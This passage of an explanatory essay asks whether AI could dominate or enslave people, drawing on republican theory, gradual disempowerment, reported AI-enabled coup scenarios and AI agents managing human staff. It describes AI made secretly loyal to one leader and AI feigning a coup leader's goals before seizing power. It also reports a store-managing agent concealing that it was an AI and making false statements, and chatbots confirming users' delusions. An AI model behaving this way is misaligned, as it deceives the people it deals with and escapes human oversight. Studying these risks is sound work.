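Lovett and Pettit (2019) reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that a group does not have a power just because its members would have it if they cooperated. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom could overpower her. Even if two of them both want to attack her, they cannot do it together until each knows what the other wants and they have a plan. Finding out is risky, because in a healthy society a neighbour approached with the idea will probably be horrified. By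 contrast, each white customer of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century knew that the others would back him if he told a Black customer to leave. The white customers therefore dominated the Black customer even if they let him drink his coffee in peace.

The same reasoning applies to the people as a whole. Citizens can restrain their government when they know that others will join them in resisting a coup. This does not mean they could turn on a randomly chosen person, and the habits that help them restrain a government would probably make that harder. Pettit's 2026 paper compares them to drivers, who avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

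The reply works well for strangers in a park, but less well for the slave with three masters, because the masters could reach an understanding in one short conversation. Lovett and Pettit grant that the slave may have good reason to fear the masters, but attribute this to the chance that they will form a team, not to a power they already have. That difference may matter little to the slave. Simpson answered Lovett and Pettit in *Freedom and Trust* (2019), and Moen, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, holds that republican freedom may be possible but that its demand for protection is too vague for a definite verdict.

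Whoever is right about people, the reply doesn't help the subjects of a single superintelligence, because it would not need accomplices. Many separate AI agents are a harder case. Neighbours struggle to gang up because they don't know what the others want and it is dangerous to ask. Copies of the same AI model might be able to predict one another's behaviour and could exchange messages in seconds, so they would be more like the customers in the café than the neighbours in the park.

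Simpson's own conclusion is more favourable to a friendly AI. If freedom among people already depends on virtue, an AI's good character might count too. But in an ordinary society many people would have to turn bad together before a typical person was in danger, whereas under a superintelligence one change of mind would be enough.

### What is wrong with being a pet

The political philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. In his view, the main wrong is subordination, or ranking below someone as their inferior. Pettit's 2026 paper compares subordination with being under someone's power. The first can exist without the second, for instance when others have more influence or receive more respect for no good reason. But subordination exists only if people register it. It disappears if the stronger party neither uses nor welcomes the advantage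 and the weaker party refuses to submit.

Pettit illustrates the difference with Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald has power over his wife Nora under the law and customs of the time. If the problem is subordination, Torvald could solve it by wishing Nora well and regretting his power over her, but if it is domination, the law has to change whatever his attitude.

A pet usually suffers both domination and subordination. A dog depends on its owner for everything, and it watches the owner's face and tries to please. Sparrow expects people under a superintelligence to behave in the same way, pandering to it in case it turns against them. If they refused to, and the AI was modest and never mentioned its power, the subordination would end, but the AI could still do whatever it liked with them. Even if it hid its power so completely that people felt inferior to no one, they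 could do as they wished only because the AI allowed it. Domination is therefore the more basic wrong in the pet scenario.

An AI may also not be able to subordinate anyone in Kolodny's sense. He restricts subordination to relations between natural persons, because he thinks it makes no sense to rank a person below a collective body such as a state. That is reasonable for a tax office, but it seems too strict for a single AI that people talk to every day and that outperforms them at nearly everything.

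Sparrow confuses the two wrongs when he argues that people would fail the eyeball test because they would not be a superintelligence's equals. Being less intelligent than someone is not the same as being in their power, and patients are not the slaves of cleverer doctors. Lovett and Pettit also stress that the test cannot show whether a power exists. They compare it to checking that a child's spots have gone, which is a sign of recovery from measles only if the child had measles. The eyeball test likewise shows whether people have enough protection against a power already known to exist. Whether an AI has such power depends on what it can do.

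### Whether something without a will can dominate

On Pettit's theory, only an agent can dominate, so people who live beneath a volcano are in danger but have no master. Laws, customs and poverty can put some people at the mercy of others, but they do not themselves dominate anyone in the basic sense.

Pettit defines an agent as a system that reliably pursues a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of those circumstances. An agent does not need feelings, and companies and states can qualify. So can a team of lifeguards with ready-made plans for a few kinds of emergency. If the lifeguards had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the swimmers. An AI agent that finds another way to its goal when a website blocks it fits the definition at least as well as the lifeguards do.

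Pettit adds that a dominator must know about its power. Suppose an AI runs a city's electricity supply but does not know that it could make people obey by threatening to cut them off. It has the means to coerce them but not yet the power. It could acquire the power just by working this out, without gaining access to anything new.

Simpler software, like the program that sets the quotas in the labour camp, is not a master on this account. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media already threaten republican freedom, which he describes as freedom from unaccountable power. On Pettit's theory, a complaint that such an algorithm dominates people is usually about the people or companies that can change how it works.

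The theory has a strange consequence for a rigid program that nobody can change and that goes on enforcing its dead makers' rules with armed robots. If the program is too simple to be an agent, the people under it have no master, even though they can do less of what they want than the subjects of a kindly superintelligence. Simpson suggests that this lack of intentions could be useful, because a machine might protect people from one another without their needing anyone's permission to be safe. In a related passage from 1997, which Luck quotes, Pettit conceded that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he described. The requirement of agency also affects Sparrow's doubt about an AI that is incapable of wanting harm. If such an AI is not an agent, it could not be a master, though it might be dangerous.

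### The reserve and the AI government

Under the 1926 definition, the people an AI confines to a reserve are probably not slaves. The citizens of the AI government, who live much as they like under a ruler nobody can remove, are not slaves either.

Pettit's 2026 paper describes three ways in which a state can dominate its citizens. It can have the power to confine them, to single some of them out for worse treatment, or to impose whatever laws it likes on everyone. The AI that runs the reserve is using the first power, so the inhabitants are unfree on both Berlin's theory and Pettit's. The AI government isn't using any of these powers in a way its citizens would notice. But it could close the borders tomorrow, persecute anyone it chose or rewrite the law, so its citizens are also unfree on Pettit's theory.

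Democratic governments also make decisions that people hate, and Pettit offers a test for when such decisions are domination. Suppose a government decides to build a prison near someone's home. If citizens share equally in an adequate system of control over the government, that person has good reason to regard the decision as bad luck and not as the work of a hostile will. An AI ruler would fail this test because the people it governed would have no share in controlling it, even though an impartial one might give better assurance against hostility than human officials do.

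Giving people a share in government might be difficult even if the AI agreed to it. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Rost's conditions for government by a far more capable AI include non-domination, accountability and corrigibility (people's ability to correct it). A court could strike down a superintelligence's law, but the judges would first have to understand its purpose and effects, and they might have only the AI's explanation to go on.

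People in both places are slaves by Sparrow's reasoning. This republican sense of slavery draws attention to the danger before anything bad has happened, because it applies as soon as a superintelligence has the power of an owner. The 1926 definition applies only once the superintelligence exercises that power, when it may be too late to resist. The republican sense also points to the right remedy, which is to put a check on the AI and not just make it behave more kindly.

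The disadvantage is that the word no longer distinguishes between very different lives. The citizens of the AI government, the inhabitants of the reserve and the prisoners in the labour camp would all be slaves, and so would the subjects of any human dictator whom nobody could restrain. American colonists used the word this loosely in the 1770s, when they complained that a parliament in which they had no vote was reducing them to slavery. Some of them owned slaves, and Samuel Johnson asked at the time why the loudest cries for liberty came from slave drivers.

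"Domination" accurately describes what is wrong with the AI government, and it also applies to the reserve. Using it for both, and keeping "slavery" for cases like the labour camp, would not weaken Sparrow's argument against building a superintelligence. That argument depends on the machine's unchecked power, not on what life under it is called.

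## Losing power without being enslaved by a machine

People use the word "enslavement" for several futures in which no machine owns anyone. Humanity might lose its influence without anyone setting out to rule it. People might let machines decide for them because they like the results. Or some people might use AI to control everyone else, which could be slavery in the legal sense, but with human masters.

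### Disempowerment without a master

Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment, and only domination requires a master. Domination is a kind of power over others, but not all such power is harmful. An honourable basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but the players agree to this and benefit from it, so the coach does not disempower them. An AI would dominate people if its power over them were illegitimate, for instance if it used an army to force them to work on its projects or to stop them from building a rival system.

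AI systems could incapacitate humanity without giving anyone orders. Suppose they pursue a goal that is always easier to achieve with more resources, and they take so much land and energy that people can no longer feed and house themselves. Their goal need not involve people at all. Bales thinks this is most plausible if some systems have goals with no natural limit, though a great many systems with modest goals could together have the same effect, as locusts do.

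People could be disenfranchised and still live well. In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People would run their own affairs but have no say in almost everything else that happened in the galaxy. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

Bales writes about takeovers, in which AI systems actively seize power. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people might lose power without one, which they called gradual disempowerment. Their argument starts from two reasons why institutions serve people. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs workers. These people can strike, emigrate, desert or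 do their jobs badly, so treating them too harshly hurts the institution. This second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every modern society.

AI could reduce the need for people one job at a time:

1. A company replaces staff with AI because it is cheaper, and competitors that refuse to do the same lose business.
2. As wages shrink, the state collects less tax from workers and more from companies that run on AI, so it has more reason to please the companies.
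3. AI also produces more of the news, entertainment and conversation that shape what people want.
4. Each change makes the others easier. Rich companies can lobby for looser rules, and a public that gets its opinions from AI may not object.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the political end point of this account as a state that governs effectively but no longer has mechanisms for democratic participation. People might eventually be unable to secure even what they need to live, without any AI system having rebelled.

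Oil states offer some evidence for the mechanism. Many governments that are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes give their citizens generous benefits but little say in how they are governed, though scholars dispute how much of this is due to oil. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlive the need that helped create them, at least if they are strong before the money arrives, although Norway still needs its people to work.

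Jedlička mainly objects that nobody in the story resists. All the feedback in it makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies also organise against changes they dislike. They react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. If enough people expect AI to make them powerless, serious conflict could break out long before AI could make them so. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

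There are already signs of resistance. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. This supports Jedlička's claim that people will not stay passive, but it does not show that they will succeed. Some opponents may only want the data centre built somewhere else. Resistance also works best while people still have work they can refuse to do.

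The law might protect people after that. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the worry about gradual disempowerment partly by pointing out that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that rights to own property and make contracts keep the peace only while an AI gains more from continued trade than from breaking the rules, and that those gains fall to zero once the AI no longer depends on people. After that point, laws would protect people only if something still made the AI obey them. Otherwise people might keep their formal authority but lose their actual influence, like the British monarch, who still signs every law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also raises the possibility of such a loss.

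A related objection comes from biology, where some very unequal partners have stayed together for a long time. Humans, for instance, have kept their domesticated animals. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* replies that people would be the domesticated partner in this comparison, which is close to what Butler imagined in 1863.

The hardest objection to answer concerns ownership. If AI does all the work, its profits still belong to someone, and shareholders will presumably spend them on things that people want. Most people would then lose power to a small group of owners, not to machines. The owners might not understand what their companies were doing, but they would have the money and the motive to find out, and AI that did what they asked could help them. For humanity as a whole to lose power, something else would have to go wrong, such as AI systems no longer serving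 their owners. Gradual disempowerment explains how most people could lose their bargaining power better than it explains how everyone could.

None of this is slavery, because nobody exercises an owner's powers over anyone. On Pettit's theory, it is domination only if some agent ends up with unchecked power. Calling it enslavement also misleads people about the remedy. They would have to change the rules under which companies and governments compete, because there would be no master to overthrow or persuade.

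### Willing dependence

People can also give up decisions because they would rather not make them. Philosophers have long discussed the happy slave, who is content to obey a master, and some people already treat chatbots a little like masters. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify and summarise the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

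Some users called the chatbot "Master" or "owner", asked its permission for basic decisions and said they submitted to it. Others had it write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Some who sent messages the chatbot had drafted later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

Serious cases were rare. In the most common kind, the conversation could badly distort the user's beliefs, for instance because the chatbot confirmed a delusion. Such cases made up 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with a hundred million daily conversations. Personal topics were riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software.

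In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with this potential received more approval than average. Developers train chatbots partly on such preferences, so they could reward a system for making people dependent. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings might also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The result weakens the hope that loyal AI advisers would warn people who were losing power, because people may prefer an adviser that tells them what they want to hear.

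Nobody in these conversations was a slave, because a user who wrote "I submit" could still close the window, and the chatbot could not punish them. Sharma and colleagues also do not treat deference as harmful in itself, since some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. They are concerned with whether someone ends up with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that do not fit their own values.

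A harder question is whether people could consent to a machine's permanent authority. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should let people do as they like if they harm nobody else, but he made an exception for a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we respect a person's choices out of regard for his freedom, and this choice would end that freedom. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require anyone to be "free not to be free". The philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed, writing in 1974 that a free system would allow people to sell themselves. Irreversibility alone cannot be what is wrong with the contract, because societies accept some choices that nobody can undo, such as donating a kidney. Selling oneself into slavery differs from donating a kidney because it gives up every later decision.

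Mill's exception still lets a man serve a master for as long as he likes. The law only refuses to help the master keep him once he changes his mind, which does the servant no harm while he is happy. The same rule suits machines, so consent can make it legitimate for an AI to run much of someone's life, provided that the person can withdraw that consent. Courts have taken a similar view of human masters. The women in Wei Tang's brothel had agreed to come and work there, but their condition was still slavery.

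The consent must also be genuine. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if freedom meant just getting what you want, a master could free his slaves by training them to want less. An AI that shaped people's wishes could get their consent to almost anything, so their contentment would be weak evidence that they were free.

Consent is harder still to obtain from a whole society. Adults who vote to hand their government to an AI can consent for themselves, but not for the people who voted against it or for children not yet born. Elections partly solve this problem by letting people choose again, but an irrevocable handover would take away that chance.

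People must also remain able to use their right to withdraw. Minsky pointed out that a law letting people switch off AI is of little use if nobody can run the power grid without it. Not every lost skill matters like this. Sharma and colleagues note that people who can no longer navigate by the stars are no less empowered if they have satellite navigation. The skills that matter most are the ones people would need to take a decision back.

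### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Proponents compare AI with self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive less if the cars prove safer than human drivers, and that if an AI can prevent disasters better than anyone else, it would be irrational or even wrong to stop it.

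The account of employees' views came from unnamed people who knew of internal discussions. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said publicly in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

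Executives at rival companies had already spoken out against such a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible", according to Castro. Elon Musk repeated his view that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", which is similar to Minsky's prediction about pets.

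Amodei replied on the day the report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and he said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He argued that even if an autocracy made decisions more efficiently, this would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Mills adds in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei.

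Amodei's distinction is useful but does not settle every case. A passenger can get out of a self-driving car, and a patient can refuse a drug. But in a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested as one possibility an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. An AI could do this task from beginning to end, and the task is also a large part of governing. Whether the people affected can overrule the AI and take the job back is a better test than the kind of job.

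The AI industry's willingness is also doubtful. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball criticises what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will take over the running of society. Ball is the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, but he writes for himself. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports on the Harvard lecture on which the essay draws. There he said that people in the industry share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone. "It's not my preferred outcome," the employee said, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. Mill would not say that people who are resigned to an outcome because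 they see no alternative have consented to it.

Critics doubt that the executives' statements change much. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Williams argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies know a handover is unpopular and a bad solution but have no better plan. The only better alternative Mowshowitz knows of is not building superintelligent AI. Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly reject rule by AI, so the disagreement is over whether their companies' products will lead to it anyway.

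### People who rule by means of AI

In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man could hold millions in servitude. He wrote that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so his subjects must lend him the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. In his account, five or six people have direct access to the tyrant, several hundred profit under them, and several thousand more under those. His remedy was for people to stop serving the tyrant.

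Modern dictators have needed even more helpers. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Helpers can also refuse to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, troops did not carry out the planned assault on the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

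Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could seize a state, argues that advanced AI could remove this need for helpers. Software could replace informers by reading everyone's messages and overseers by watching everyone's work, and robots could replace soldiers. The report describes three ways this could help someone take power.

The most direct route to this loss of power is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a foreign rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority if the two conflict. Some of the robots then obey illegal orders that could enable a coup.

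The head of an AI company who had replaced the staff with obedient AI systems could also order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to that one person. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and the military would eventually buy some of them. As a proof of concept, researchers have already built AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into a state's existing robots. They might not need to control all of a country's forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

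After such a coup, the new ruler could replace workers who went on strike and eventually the allies who had helped. La Boétie's remedy would no longer work, because people cannot bring down a ruler by withdrawing services that the ruler does not need.

The full scenario requires AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, and robots that can do the work of soldiers and labourers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to below $1. But such robots cannot yet match people at most physical work. Spying needs only software, and language models can already read and summarise far more messages than the Stasi's informers could. A ruler would therefore still need people to make arrests for some time after informers became unnecessary.

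People under such a ruler could be slaves in the legal sense, like the prisoners in the invented labour camp, with the ruler as master and the AI as overseer. Whether their forced labour would be profitable depends partly on the cost of supervision. But a human ruler can want slaves for reasons other than profit, as Radomir Kovač and some of the slaveholders in Patterson's study did. It is unclear whether an AI would have any such desire, so the premise about motive is easier to satisfy when the master is human.

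### How the two dangers are connected

The main reason to think that people with AI are a greater danger than AI itself is that human beings have enslaved one another for thousands of years, and an AI that helped them would need no goals of its own. It would only have to be capable and obedient, and developers are trying to make AI both. *Misalignment or misuse?* presents this as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If such an AI is misaligned, it might take over, and if it is aligned, the people who control it might misuse it. The paper concludes that humanity could escape both outcomes with some luck.

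But a human seizure of power could also lead to an AI takeover. Most people would oppose a coup, so its leader would have to rely on AI and get rid of staff who might object. Those staff might also have noticed that the AI had aims of its own. Forethought warns that AI systems could help a coup succeed while only pretending to share the leader's goals, then seize power themselves. If the AI instead handed power to the leader, that would be some evidence that it was obedient, though it might also be keeping the leader as a front.

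Conversely, a government that feared uncontrolled AI might make a coup easier by putting all advanced development under a single authority, which would give a few officials exclusive access to the technology. Forethought therefore advises against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Gradual disempowerment would make any ruler, human or machine, harder to resist, because people whose work nobody needed would have less power.

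Several precautions address both dangers. Forethought recommends that independent groups test AI systems for hidden loyalties, that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It also recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups. This last proposal could weaken human control, since an AI that can refuse a dictator's orders can also refuse legitimate ones. The risk is smaller if the AI may decline to act but may not resist when people try to correct it or switch it off.

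## How AI systems direct human work today

AI systems in 2026 still depend on people for almost all manual work. They get this help by paying for it, giving instructions on an employer's behalf, or persuading people. The better these methods work, the weaker the premise that enslaving people would serve an AI better than the alternatives.

### Hiring people through a website

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands and online tasks. Semafor, citing WIRED, lists early jobs such as counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more.

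An agent reaches the site either through its API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Hiring someone then takes four steps:

1. The agent posts a task with a description, a price and the number of workers it wants. It can also search for a worker by skill, place and hourly rate and book that person directly.
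2. People apply, and the agent chooses among them.
3. The site holds the payment in escrow, so neither side has the money while the work is going on.
4. The worker does the task and sends proof, such as a photograph, and the site releases the payment.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Posters had created 204 of them on the ordinary web page and 99 through channels meant for programs (52 through the API and 47 through MCP). The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10.

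Programmatic posts don't necessarily come from autonomous AIs. A person can write a short script that posts a hundred jobs, or approve every step an AI takes through MCP. Conversely, an AI that operates a normal web browser looks like a human visitor. The site's labels don't help, since they described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 programmatic ones. Someone who took a job there had no reliable way to know whether the employer was a person.

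Mehta and Deshkumar found several signs of automation. One account, which sometimes used the name "Claude", posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system posted seven jobs that asked workers to phone an organisation and send the answers to web addresses that passed them directly to software. These patterns are good evidence that programs posted the jobs, but a script written by a person would produce them too. A few listings look more like an agent acting for itself. In one, an account called Clawdia asked for an item to be delivered to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. In another, the poster offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, saying "I need a body." A person could have written either listing, the second perhaps as a joke.

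RentAHuman's most quoted figures are counts of sign-ups, not completed work. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening and advertised more than 787,000 profiles in early December. But posters had marked only 37 of the 303 listings in February as completed, and in 35 of those no worker had filled a place. Posters can close a job whether or not anyone did it. The home page also advertised 12,049 "bounties", the site's word for tasks, which is equal to the number of worker places in the 303 listings. A single listing could have 500 places for people to follow a social media account.

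The typical listing attracted 29 applications, so work was scarcer than people willing to do it. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. Whoever posted the job never accepted the application or paid, so they got the work done with only a false promise.

The market had grown only slightly by the end of May. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that posters had already cancelled 531 of them. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no task left 779 listings. Of these, 676 were labelled as requested by a human and 72 as requested by an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 account names. Two competing sites had almost no listings.

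The audit was mainly about what workers must do to prove that they have finished a job. About 37% of the 779 listings asked for a photograph, 31% for proof of identity and 19% for work or evidence on several occasions. Jobs from agents and bots were more likely than jobs from people to require physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75% against 55%). YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis. A real difference would make sense, because software has no other way to check that a physical job was done.

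In the February data, eight listings sought people to commit fraud, such as opening online accounts in bulk, and another offered $60 an hour to someone who would pose as a different person in job interviews and daily meetings. A worker who sees only one small task may not know what it is for. People appear to have been behind the clearest cases of fraud, and Mehta and Deshkumar found only suggestive evidence that agents had used the site in ways their users had not approved. But an agent with a harmful plan could still hire people in the same way, and would not have to threaten anyone.

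### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, has put two of them in charge of human staff. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop managed by an agent named Luna, which is built on Anthropic's Claude. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a payment card and internet access. Luna's task was to set up the shop and run it profitably.

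Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who were curious about the project, because they had no retail experience. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might put good candidates off.

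Reports differ on how many people Luna hired. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mentions two full-time workers, while *the first human fired by ai* (Pirate Wires, 2026) reports three hires before the dismissal, at least one of them part-time. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, including changes to staff schedules, mostly without human approval. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna watched its employees and made false statements about the store.

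Many of Luna's decisions were poor. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shop front in San Francisco. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. By August the shop's balance had fallen to about $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

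The café in Stockholm opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Euronews (2026) reports that Mona obtained the permits, designed the menu, found suppliers, and recruited baristas through online advertisements and phone interviews. Mona had worked out that the café needed people to make the coffee. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that after its first weeks the café had made a little over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Lichtenberg reports that Swedish labour inspectors examined the café and passed it.

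Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas pointed this out, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. The staff put such purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects to Mona's effect on people outside the cafe. Mona applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and it sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to undo its own mistakes. Unlike the baristas, the police officers and suppliers had not agreed to work for an AI, but they spent time on its requests anyway. This is a very mild way of getting work from people without their consent, and probably the most common so far.

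### The dismissal of August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee. As far as the company knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's own staff handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness.

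Luna let an employee's lateness continue for months. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action affecting the contract because the handbook had disappeared from its working memory. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna still first proposed a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after a staff member told it about earlier warnings and prompted it again, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that the news was best delivered in a conversation, so a human had to do it.

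Luna's instructions had little effect before this. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) recounts that the employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to the store while nobody else was minding the shop, and Luna replied "STOP". A colleague told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". But Ynetnews, drawing on a report in TIME, says that other employees found it "nauseating" and "disgusting" to answer to an algorithm.

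The workers' legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company has said. Luna therefore has only the authority that Andon Labs gives it. It can recommend a dismissal, but the company can refuse to carry it out, pay the worker anyway, or replace Luna with another model. Andon Labs itself dismissed the worker whom headlines called the first human fired by an AI. It acted on Luna's recommendation, which its staff had pressed Luna to make.

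This gentleness may not last. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, thinks a human manager would have acted much sooner, but he warns that developers are training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". When Andon Labs replayed the case with other models, the most capable ones made the same decision as Luna and the weaker ones hesitated more. By December, when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* came out, the screen in the shop showed that Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available to the public, and a more capable manager would be less likely to lose its own handbook.

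### Software that sets pay, shifts and penalties

Far more people already take orders from simpler programs. Algorithmic management is the use of software for part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting pay, watching the work or penalising mistakes. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), an OECD study, surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries. About 90% of firms in the United States used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The survey counted fairly ordinary software, so these figures don't measure how much power the tools have. Nearly two-thirds of managers had some concern about the tools, most often that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, that the tools' logic was hard to follow, or that they did too little to protect workers' health.

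Software has the most power over workers where it does nearly all of a supervisor's work. A ride-hailing app offers a driver a trip at a price the driver did not negotiate, records whether the driver accepts, and collects a rating from the passenger. If the ratings fall too low, the company can close the driver's account. In a warehouse, a handheld scanner records how long a worker spends on each item, and a program compares that time with a quota.

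How harshly such programs treat workers depends mostly on the rules their owners give them, and a program far less capable than Luna can be much harsher. In 2019, The Verge reported that Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year for missing productivity targets. A lawyer for the company described a system that generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, although supervisors could override it. The system only had to compare each worker's productivity with a target, whereas Luna could discuss an employee's character and still let 17 late arrivals pass.

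Workers in the European Union can contest some of these decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that people had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that the reviewers' role was little more than symbolic and that the drivers had a right to an explanation. A more recent EU directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

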